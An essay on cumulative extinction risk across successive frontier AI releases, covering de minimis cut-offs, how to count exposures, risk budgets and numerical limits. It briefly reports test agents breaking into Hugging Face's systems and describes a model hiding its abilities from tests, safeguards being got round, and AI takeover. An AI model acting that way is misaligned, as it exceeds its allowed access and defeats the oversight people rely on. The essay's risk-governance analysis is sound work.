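The importance of a probability also depends on how many people face it. Peterson, who defended a vague cut-off in an earlier paper, thought nobody would doubt that a one-in-a-trillion lifetime risk of death is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine a world of 10²⁰ people. If each person faced that risk, about 100 million would die.

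### Slipping under the cut-off

The same thing can happen when one activity consists of many small acts. Suppose regulators ignore any release with an extinction risk below one in a million. A company could then release a model with a 1% risk as 20,000 small updates, each with a risk of one in two million. Regulators would ignore every update, but the total risk would still be about 1%. The company might do this without intending to deceive anyone, because developers often have good reasons to make changes gradually.

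Lundgren and Stefánsson turn this problem into a dilemma. If regulators apply the cut-off locally, to one community or one decision at a time, they can approve a set of risks that together make somebody's death almost certain. In one of Kosonen's examples, a person fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. The bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person but likely to hit someone. If everyone in the crowd ignores the risk to themselves, they may all welcome a shot that will probably injure one of them.

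If regulators apply the cut-off globally instead, they have to consider the whole population over time. To judge one new chemical, they would need to know which chemicals people will introduce later and how much risk those will add, which nobody can know. A cut-off was appealing because it would save busy people from thinking about trivial risks, but the global version saves them very little of that work.

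Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to ignoring small risks completely, even in a single decision. Two playground paints might be identical except that one has a tiny probability of giving cancer to a child with a rare condition. Someone who ignores that risk must call the paints equally good, though the harmless one is plainly better. Similarly, a developer who ignores small risks could decline a free safety measure because the danger it removed was below the cut-off.

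Using small risks to break ties would solve the paint problem, but Kosonen finds that it still gives wrong answers in more complicated cases. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tries to rescue cut-offs by sorting risks by how abnormal they are rather than how improbable. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* replies that the paint example works just as well against his version. Abnormality also seems a poor test for extinction risks, since nearly anything that could wipe out humanity would be highly abnormal.

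Others defend cut-offs on practical grounds. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, report that Aven and Seif call the principle a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Aven and Seif have a point, because nobody can investigate every conceivable danger. But ignoring small risks to save effort is safe only if someone periodically checks what the ignored risks add up to.

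Cut-offs can also lead people to ignore their chance of preventing a disaster. Kosonen imagines an asteroid on course to hit Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. But if each operator ignores a tiny chance of success, nobody goes to the small trouble of firing, and the asteroid hits. To avoid this, the operators have to consider what they can achieve together.

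Monton and another philosopher, Nicholas Smith, apply the same idea to one person's choices over time. Kosonen reports that they say a person should judge similar choices together and ignore a probability only if the total stays below the cut-off. They assume that rational people can commit themselves to future choices, as humanity would need to do to stop after five releases. Pruss (2022) takes a similar approach to small chances of a huge benefit. He suggests applying the cut-off to whole policies, because someone who lives for ever and turns down the same small chance each time is almost sure to miss an infinite amount of value.

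A cut-off that applies to the whole series makes it pointless to divide a release into 20,000 updates, because regulators would count the full 1% either way. But they would have to count a flaw that all 20,000 updates might share only once, because it is a single uncertainty. Kosonen makes a similar point about Pascal's mugger. Even if a vast number of people all meet him, the chance that at least one of them receives the prize is still tiny, since either he has magical powers or he doesn't.

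Regulators could limit the total risk of extinction even if, as Lundgren and Stefánsson could object, nobody can foresee a whole series of AI releases any more than a whole century of new chemicals. Few activities could plausibly cause human extinction, so regulators could keep a running total of the risks people had already taken and refuse the next one if it would push the total over the limit.

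## What counts as an exposure in frontier AI

To keep a running total of the extinction risk from AI, regulators would first have to decide what to count. Between 9 and 18 November 2026, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI released the eight models listed in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a count of new underlying models would be seven at most. A count of only the models that took the overall lead might be one or two. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead one independent ranking.

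The total risk is the same whichever unit we choose. If those eight releases carried a combined risk of 0.8%, we could count them as eight exposures of about 0.1% each or as one exposure of 0.8%. But the risk per exposure has to match the unit. Someone who estimates a risk of about 0.1% for a major new model can't also apply that figure to every minor variant, or the estimated total will rise whenever a company sells the same model under a second name.

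An exposure could be a training run, a period of internal use, a public release, or a year of continued use. Public release is a natural unit for misuse, because a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon usually can't use a model until its developer offers it to the public. It is a worse unit for an AI takeover, which could begin before release.

### Danger before release

Counting only public releases could miss exposures, because a model capable of seizing control might try to do so during training or while only its developer's staff are using it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents being tested in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

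Suppose a model carries an extinction risk of 0.02% during training, 0.03% while only its developer uses it, and 0.05% after release. Its total risk is about 0.1%, but half of that comes before anyone decides whether to release it. A rule that applies only at release can therefore prevent at most the other half. If the company trains five such models, uses them all internally, and releases one, the total risk is about 0.3%, three times what we would get by counting only the released model.

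Training runs are also an imperfect unit. Developers run many small experiments that could hardly endanger anyone, and they may turn one large run into several products. A model that keeps learning after release can become more dangerous without another formal training run.

For most purposes, it makes sense to count each substantially new model as one exposure, which begins when training starts and includes the risk from every later stage. This avoids counting Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as two unrelated dangers, though the version with fewer safeguards may still add some risk. It also includes models that are never released.

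### Weights that nobody can recall

How long a model remains a danger depends partly on who holds its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Most leading developers keep the weights on computers they control and let customers use the model over the internet, so the developers can change its safeguards or withdraw it. For example, TecAdmin lists 9 November 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Fable 5.2, so customers should have at least a year to use it, but Anthropic can eventually end that use.

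A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model. Other people can copy the weights, pass them on and train the model further, which may remove its safeguards. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability two years later, the developer can offer a safer version and governments can ban the old one, but nobody can be sure of finding and deleting every copy. Publishing therefore creates a risk that lasts as long as someone has a copy and a computer that can run it.

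Counting a model's risk once or for every year it is in use can make a large difference to the total. Suppose developers publish the weights of five models at the start of every year for 20 years. If each model carries a single extinction risk of 0.01%, the hundred models carry a total risk of about 1%. If each model instead carries that risk every year and all of them stay in use, the total is about 10%, because the earliest models add to the risk in each of the 20 years.

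The yearly risk from a particular model may well fall as people build better defences and stronger models make it obsolete. It could also rise for a time if the computers it needs become cheaper or people find new ways to use it. The developer can no longer do much to influence either change.

The eight models from November all have closed weights, but open models are not far behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into its Capabilities Index. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026, scores about 152, between the record scores that OpenAI and Google set in October and November 2025. If that gap persists, anyone could download a model with a new ability about seven or eight months after the ability first appears in a closed model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek claims that its own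 open model, V4, is three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

### Counting one series

The models that set a new high score on Epoch AI's index when they came out are a convenient series to count. Its table lists 18 of them, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also appear to have taken the lead in September 2026, which makes about 20 in three and a half years.

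If each of the 20 models carried an extinction risk of 0.1%, the cumulative risk would be 2.0%. At 2% each, it would be 33%. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the risk of any of these models. The table shows how much the cumulative risk changes if we keep the same risk per exposure but count something else as an exposure.

| What we count | Number | Total at 0.1% each | Total at 2% each |
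|---|---|---|---|
| Years since GPT-4 | 3.5 | 0.35% | 6.8% |
| Models that took the overall lead | 20 | 2.0% | 33% |
| The same, plus the best models of an older type | 25 | 2.5% | 40% |
| All models in the index | 168 | 15.5% | 97% |

The third row adds five models that led only among models that don't reason at length before answering. The last row includes many small models that were well behind the leaders at release, so applying a 2% risk to each would be absurd.

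Even the list of leaders is somewhat arbitrary. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a new leader, and it sometimes revises old scores. Claude Fable 5 beats GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in one version of its index and loses by 0.3 in another. The advances also vary in size. OpenAI's o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points in September 2024, while GPT-5 Pro beat its predecessor by 0.3 a year later. Counting releases gives these two steps the same weight, though the larger one seems more likely to have brought a new danger.

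Under the earlier test for clean records, surviving all 20 releases rules out only a constant risk above about 14% per release. The models' limited abilities are better evidence that the early risks were low, since GPT-4 could not have taken over the world whatever goals it had.

### What 10% in a decade means for one release

Some estimates cover a period of time rather than a number of models. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* both reported the figure.

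A risk of 10% in a decade is about 1% a year if we spread it evenly, ten times the 0.1% that economists often use for the background risk. To convert it into a risk per release, we need to guess how many models will come out. Since GPT-4, the typical leader has stayed at the top for about seven weeks, by Epoch AI's count. At that pace there will be about 74 new leaders in a decade, and the risk *p* of each satisfies

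(1 − *p*)⁷⁴ = 0.9

which gives *p* = 0.14%. At the slower average pace since March 2023, there would be about 57 releases, with a risk of 0.18% each. Hubinger said "over" 10%, so these averages are minimums.

These risks are far lower than the 2% that worries Häggström, even though Hubinger's estimate alarmed millions of people. If a developer said that a model had a 99.86% chance of not causing extinction, most people would probably find that reassuring. But 74 such models would together carry about a 1 in 10 chance of extinction.

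The risk very likely varies from release to release. Hubinger said Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has since joined its board, expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without more reliable alignment. Both worry mainly about systems much more capable than today's, so most of the danger should come from releases that reach or approach that level.

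If the first 64 of the 74 releases each carried a 0.01% risk, for example, the last ten would each have to carry about 1% to bring the total to 10%. If only one release could cause extinction, it would carry the whole 10%. The average of 0.14% would then be much too high for the harmless models and about 70 times too low for the dangerous one, so it could badly mislead that model's developer.

Part of the 10% may also come from models that companies never release. If so, dividing the whole figure among public releases would overstate the risk from those releases, and a rule about releases would prevent less of the risk than the calculation implies.

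### Is there any evidence for the 10%?

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) objects that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. We can estimate the chance of a plane crash from millions of flights, but there are no past AI takeovers to count, and we have no well-tested theory for calculating the probability from a model's design. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, though he knows a great deal about AI.

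Public estimates don't establish how large the risk is. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which might include disasters that humanity would survive. These people have read much of the same research and heard many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

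This is a good reason not to treat 0.14% as a measurement. Dividing a guess by 74 makes it look more precise without adding evidence. But the objection applies equally to an estimate of one in a billion. If nobody can determine the odds, a developer can't use that as evidence that they are low.

The conversion is still useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. If each of 74 releases carried a risk below 1 in 100,000, the total would be below 0.1%. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% and believes the releases are that safe must therefore think nearly all the danger comes from somewhere else, such as models in internal use.

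### How developers rate their models

AI companies mostly describe these dangers in words or by what a model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish their assessments in *system cards*, technical reports on how they built and tested a model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares how open and checkable the three companies' cards are, not how dangerous the models are.

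In its system cards, Anthropic rates *alignment risk*, which is roughly the risk of serious harm from a model acting against its makers' intentions. Anthropic (2026) rated this risk "very low" for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after correcting the summary from "low" on 25 June to match the body of the card. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June, Anthropic again rated the risk "very low", but higher than for earlier Sonnet models, so the risk can rise while the rating stays the same.

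By the time it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", saying it had become more uncertain after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. This was a sensible response to new evidence, but such ratings are hard to add up across models. Nobody can say what total risk five "low" ratings and three "very low" ones imply. The ratings also cover catastrophic harm, which is a broader category than extinction.

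OpenAI uses capability levels in its Preparedness Framework. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model is the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model. A capability level is easier to test than a probability of extinction, but it doesn't measure the risk that remains once the protections are in place.

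Outsiders often can't check that remaining risk. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way round its safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Writing in Transformer, Shakeel Hashim complained that AI companies assess their own models and make the final decision about what to release, though he did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous.

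The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to set criteria for accepting a model's risks. But we know of no developer or regulator that publishes an estimate of the total extinction risk across successive models or across companies, though someone may keep one privately.

In a passage from the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic expresses concern about speeding up AI development as a whole. It was uncertain how serious this risk was, but it added safeguards related to the development of frontier language models. The concern matters for any count of exposures because a model that is harmless by itself could still raise the total risk by helping people build dangerous models sooner, or build more of them.

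### When each model is compared with the last

Developers can also judge a new model by comparing it with one already in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated a very low alignment risk, and that it has no new worrying alignment properties. This comparison resembles a *marginal risk* test, which estimates how much a release would add to existing danger.

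The test works fairly well for misuse. If criminals can already use one model to plan a cyberattack, an equally capable model with equally strong safeguards probably gives them little extra help. Withholding the second model would prevent hardly any harm and would deprive everyone else of its benefits.

The argument that a new model adds little risk when another already exists works less well for takeover, because each model could fail in its own way. Fable 5's existence does not stop a different model from trying to seize control. The second model adds little risk only if it is safe itself, or if some shared defence would stop both.

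A marginal test can also let the risk grow a little at a time. Suppose regulators approve any model that is at most 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available, and the first model carries an extinction risk of 0.01%. If every new model reaches that limit, the twentieth carries a risk of 0.06%, and the cumulative risk is still only 0.6%. The fiftieth also passes the test, but it carries a risk of just over 1%, more than a hundred times that of the first, and the cumulative risk has reached 11%.

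Competition makes this easier. If one company releases a slightly riskier model, its rival can use that model as the baseline for its own next release, and the first company can then do the same. Neither has to break the rule or take a large step, and both can correctly say that they added little to the danger the other had already created.

Regulators could prevent the drift by using a fixed baseline. If every model had to stay within 10% of the original 0.01%, fifty releases would carry a total risk of at most about 0.55%. The fixed baseline limits how fast the total grows, but each new model still adds to it.

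Any comparison also depends on having judged the earlier model correctly. Anthropic raised its risk rating for Fable 5.1 partly because of what it had learned from incidents, and those lessons may also apply to older models. If Fable 5 was riskier than Anthropic thought in June, the comparison that made Opus 5 look safe in July was less reassuring than it seemed. An error in one assessment can then affect a series of later ones.

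### The developers' case for judging each model separately

Developers still have good reasons to assess one model at a time. Tests can reveal a specific fault, which the developer can then fix. OpenAI learned where it needed stronger protections by finding that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A figure for the whole industry's total risk would not have helped with that.

A new model can also be safer than the one it replaces. Suppose an old closed model carries an extinction risk of 0.05% a year, while its replacement carries 0.02% at launch and 0.01% a year afterwards. Switching reduces the total risk within a year, as long as the developer withdraws the old model. A rule that limited only the number of releases could block a safer model.

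Uncertainty about the individual risks, which developers might also cite, is a less convincing reason not to add them up. If each estimate could be ten times too low, the total could be too, but we can still learn something by calculating it with both the original estimates and ones ten times higher. A company that trusts its estimates enough to release a model should be willing to add them up.

AI companies' best argument against keeping a total of the risk themselves is that no company can see all the risks. OpenAI doesn't know what Anthropic is testing internally, and neither can inspect every model under development in China. Each company could keep a total for its own models, but calculating the total for humanity would require information from all of them.

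## A limit on total risk as the alternative to zero

Suppose the AI companies did share that information with a regulator. It could then set a *risk budget*, a ceiling on the cumulative risk from all their models, and divide it among the releases. If the ceiling is *B* and *N* models carry equal risks, solving the earlier formula for cumulative risk gives the most risk *p* that each release may carry:

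*p* = 1 − (1 − *B*)^(1/*N*)

When *B* is small, this is almost exactly *B*/*N*. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 over 100 releases therefore allows each one a risk of 1 in a million. Simple division gives a slightly stricter limit than the exact formula. With a ceiling of 10% over 100 releases, it allows each one a risk of 0.1% instead of 0.105%.

The shares don't have to be equal. A regulator could allot half of the 1 in 10,000 to one especially useful model, a risk of 1 in 20,000, and leave the other 99 with about 1 in 2 million each. But the regulator needs to know how many models to expect. If it plans for 100 and companies release 500, each with a risk of 1 in a million, the total reaches five times the ceiling.

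### A series with no last model

If releases never stop, a fixed risk allowance for each one will eventually add up to more than the total budget, *B*, so the allowances have to shrink. One simple rule gives the first release half the budget, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. The total, *B*/2 + *B*/4 + *B*/8 + ..., never exceeds *B*, however many models follow.

A gentler rule divides *B* by 1 × 2 for the first release, by 2 × 3 for the second, by 3 × 4 for the third, and so on. These shares also add up to *B* over an unlimited number of releases. The table shows what each rule allows when the ceiling is 1 in 10,000.

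| Release | Halving each time | The gentler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 5th | 1 in 320,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| 10th | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 20th | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 4.2 million |
| 100th | 1 in 10³⁴ | 1 in 101 million |

About 20 models took the overall lead in the three and a half years after GPT-4. At that pace, the halving rule would require a model's risk to be below 1 in 10 billion within four years, and nobody could check whether a model met that limit. The gentler rule stays practical for longer, but its allowances also eventually become too small to verify. Both rules give the largest allowances to whoever releases first, even if later models are more useful.

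Regulators could instead allow a fixed amount of risk each year. This gives up the ceiling on total risk, but at 1 in a million a year, it would take about 693,000 years for extinction to become more likely than not. That yearly risk is slightly below the upper bound on natural extinction risk that the fossil record of our genus suggests. Most people would probably accept a yearly allowance this low as close enough to a ceiling on the total.

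### Limits for aircraft and nuclear plants

Other dangerous industries already have numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

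These limits do not cap the total risk. At the aviation limit, a billion flight-hours would still result in one catastrophic failure on average. People can accept this because a crash destroys one aircraft and investigators can learn from it. Engineers can also check their estimates against long records of how parts fail.

Neither is true of extinction, so copying the aviation figure would be a mistake. An AI model that ran continuously with an extinction risk of 1 in a billion per hour would carry a risk of about 1 in 114,000 over a year and 1 in 1,100 over a century.

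### How low should the limit be?

Stuart Russell proposed a yearly limit on the risk from AI in his testimony of 2 December 2025 for the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He said the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that humanity would accept something closer to "1 in 100 million per year" (quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*). This is partly a claim about public opinion, and he cited no survey to support it.

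In an interview reproduced in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reached a similar figure with a different argument. If we accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, he argued, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. That limit is only 10 to 100 times stricter, although extinction is far more than 100 times as bad. If a meltdown killed 8,000 people, extinction would kill a million times as many, and scaling the limit by deaths would give 1 in 10 trillion.

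The physicist Adrian Kent had already done this kind of scaling for particle colliders in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). Some people feared that a collider at Brookhaven in New York might create a particle of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. One group of physicists had shown that the risk over the machine's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million. Kent multiplied this bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 deaths on average. He thought nobody would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

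Kent based his limit on British rules for nuclear waste. For accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people, the rules required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below 1 in a million a year. The world's population was more than a billion times larger than such a group, so he concluded that a consistent limit for killing everyone would be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years lowered it to 10⁻²².

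The table compares these limits with two others that Kent discusses. He cites an interview in which Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the risk of global catastrophe had been above 3 in a million. Kent also describes an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid.

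| Proposal | Limit | Average deaths at the limit, among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, as reported | 3 in a million, once | 24,000 |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million a year | 80 a year |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion a year | 8 a year |
| Kent, from radiation rules | well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year | well below 1 in 100,000 a year |

Kent rejects the asteroid test because one existing danger doesn't justify imposing another. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could hardly defend itself by saying that far more die of natural causes. The same objection applies to Russell's comparison with asteroids, although his figure could still be a sensible limit for other reasons.

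Kent's limit depends on which policy he scales up. Governments tolerate far more deaths from road traffic than from nuclear waste, so a limit based on road deaths would be much looser. He also concedes that his limit may be too strict for an activity with large benefits. His calculation shows that a risk can sound negligible and still be far above what we accept elsewhere, but it doesn't establish what the limit should be.

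Current estimates of the risk from AI are so high that the choice among these limits hardly matters yet. Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year, for example, is a million times Russell's limit. Russell has given different multiples. In the 2025 interview, he said AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, and Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him as saying "10 to 50 million". The multiple depends on whose estimate he uses and on whether he compares a yearly limit with a yearly risk or with the total risk.

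### Budgets in recent AI proposals

Several recent papers propose budgets or limits for AI risk, though they mostly don't set a number for extinction. The most developed proposal comes from Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* describes a developer's risk tolerance as a "budget" to divide among different abilities. For example, a company that wanted a model to be good at programming might use more of its budget on the risk of cyberattacks.

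They then translate the budget into things people can measure. In one made-up example, any model that scores 60% on a certain test of hacking skill must have a specified level of security, to keep the risk of more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If the developer can't provide that security, it has to stop development until it can.

*CENTRY* (2026) divides a total risk budget among an AI system's data, hardware and models, and uses new evidence to update its estimate of how much each has used. This could show a regulator when a model in use is becoming more dangerous. But the budget covers only one system, whereas a ruin argument concerns the total risk from many systems.

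Most companies use capability thresholds rather than limits on risk, and require extra protection once a model can do certain things. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes limits on risk as more principled but harder to apply. Regulators could combine the two by setting an acceptable level of risk, working out which abilities would push the risk above that level without protection, and then testing models for those abilities.

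Companies haven't agreed on common thresholds either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their frameworks define risk levels differently, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one of them a score of 8% for how well it defines the risk the company will tolerate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) warns that without a common minimum, companies may compete by lowering their standards.

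### Who sets the limit?

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Russell has also asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each kind of harm, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Companies are poorly placed to set the limit because they profit from a high one. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from Oxford, warns that even when somebody else sets the threshold, companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below it.

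The Brookhaven case shows why technical experts shouldn't decide alone, because capable physicists made an elementary mistake about repeated risk. Those who calculated the bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years for the collider, RHIC, said that it was therefore "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent points out that the collider could complete 50 million ten-year runs in that time, and if each carried the maximum risk, the chance of destroying the Earth would be 63%.

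Kent recommends agreeing on the limit before anyone proposes a particular experiment and involving experts who have no stake in it. This would help with AI, because people can agree on a limit while disagreeing about how dangerous the models are. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another than about AI killing everyone. He and Hubinger could both support a limit of 1 in 100 million a year, even if they disagreed about whether the next model would meet it.

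### Who keeps the account?

Giving each company a separate risk budget would repeat the mistake of Häggström's imagined executive on a larger scale. By the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 developers had published or promised to publish safety frameworks. If each used up a risk budget of 1 in 10,000, the total risk would be about 1 in 625.

Someone therefore has to track the total risk across the whole industry. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a coordinator modelled on bank regulation, where officials monitor the financial system as well as individual banks. The coordinator would score each model by multiplying the computing power behind it by measures of how independently it can act and how many systems it can reach. It would recalculate the score whenever the model's reach changed. The scores could help a regulator decide which models need the most scrutiny, but they measure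 how much damage a misaligned model could do and leave out how likely it is to be misaligned.

The coordinator would also have to divide the budget. If it approved models in the order they arrived, companies would race to use up the budget before their rivals did. Equal shares would avoid the race but might waste part of the budget on companies with nothing useful to release. An auction would give the shares to the highest bidders, who may not offer the public the most benefit. The best method is probably to compare proposed models at fixed intervals and approve those with the greatest public benefit for their risk. Officials would then have to judge benefits as well as risks, and companies would lobby them about both.

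The regulator also needs the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two company proposals. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's could not block a release. A limit on total risk needs something like Anthropic's version, because otherwise a company could exceed the limit and receive only a bad report.

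Countries outside the agreement are the hardest problem. Suppose the members set a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 on the world's total risk, while developers elsewhere release models with a combined risk of 1%. That risk alone is 100 times the ceiling, so the members couldn't meet the ceiling even if they released nothing. They could still limit the risk they add themselves. That would be better than abandoning the limit, since otherwise every country could use the others' recklessness as an excuse for its own.

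### What happens when the budget runs out?

Once companies have used up the whole risk budget, the regulator has to refuse any further release that carries a risk. The budget then becomes a rule of zero risk, with the same enforcement problems. A yearly allowance avoids a permanent stop but lets the total risk grow.

When a model turns out to be harmless, companies might ask the regulator to restore the part of their risk allowance that its release used up. The regulator should refuse. Every release that people survive can look harmless afterwards, so only a release that killed everyone would be sure to count against the limit, and companies could use the same allowance again and again.

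It is better to count each release's risk toward the limit as estimated from the evidence at the time. Safe experience then reduces the risk counted for later releases, but doesn't remove what was counted for earlier ones. In the earlier example of a flaw that all models might share, the risk counted falls from 0.5% for the first release to 0.04% after fifty safe ones. If the estimates are sound and their total never exceeds *B*, the chance of extinction over the whole series can't exceed *B*, even when the models share a flaw.

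The budget is harder to manage when a model already in use proves more dangerous than the regulator thought, because its continued use will take up more of the budget, perhaps including shares that other companies were counting on. The regulator could order the developer to withdraw the model. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so the regulator should count such a model's expected risk for all future years against the budget at the start.

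### Why a tiny risk is hard to prove

A budget of this kind requires people to estimate very small risks, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such estimates deserve suspicion. If a safety report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, it gives the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The argument could be wrong, and we have to include that possibility. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the total risk is

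P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

The total can't be smaller than the second term. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the chance of extinction if it is wrong is 1%. The risk is then at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the allowance of 1 in a million, even if the argument appears to prove that extinction is impossible.

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is fairly optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. In 1954 the physicists who designed the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had overlooked a reaction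 involving one form of lithium.

Long arguments are especially vulnerable to error. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in one of the safety arguments for the Brookhaven collider. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far greater than the risk it claimed to establish. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. That estimate means little for the same reason.

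Even if a risk estimate of one in a billion is as likely to be too high as too low, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be far higher. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can be certain that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that we have no more reason to fear dropping the pencil than holding on to it, so the two risks cancel out. That reply doesn't work for advanced AI, because there are specific reasons to think that building it could be dangerous.

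Developers can lower the floor with a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. The study argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that they would probably lose their electric charge only if they could also evaporate, and that if both claims were wrong, we would already have seen evidence of the danger in dense stars. Two independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, would both fail once in a million cases. With a 1% risk of extinction if both failed, the floor would drop to 1 in 100 million.

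Independence would be hard to achieve for AI. A developer might argue that a model has good goals because it behaves well in tests, and that it couldn't do much harm because it failed tests of dangerous abilities. A model that recognised the tests and hid what it could do would defeat both arguments. If the second argument failed in one in ten of the cases where the first did, the floor would be 1 in a million, which would use up the whole allowance.

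The chance of error is probably also much higher for AI than for collider physics, where well-tested theories predict what a collider will do. We can't measure that chance precisely, but Price points out that the engineers who warned about Challenger didn't base their probabilities on large trials either, and that anyone making such a decision must work with rough judgements. A regulator could use a cautious guess and lower it as the evidence improved.

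### What evidence would permit a release?

We know of no developer that has shown a frontier model's extinction risk to be below 1 in a million. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a method for giving strong assurances about large language models. A regulator enforcing a strict budget would therefore refuse the next frontier model, as it would under a rule of zero.

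The refusal depends on the numbers the regulator has chosen. If it planned for ten releases instead of a hundred, the same ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would allow a risk of 1 in 100,000 each, which a developer with one very good safety argument might just meet. A ceiling of 1% over a hundred releases would allow 1 in 10,000 each. But if a model's safety argument had a 10% chance of being wrong, and extinction had a 10% chance of happening if it was, that model alone would use up the entire 1%.

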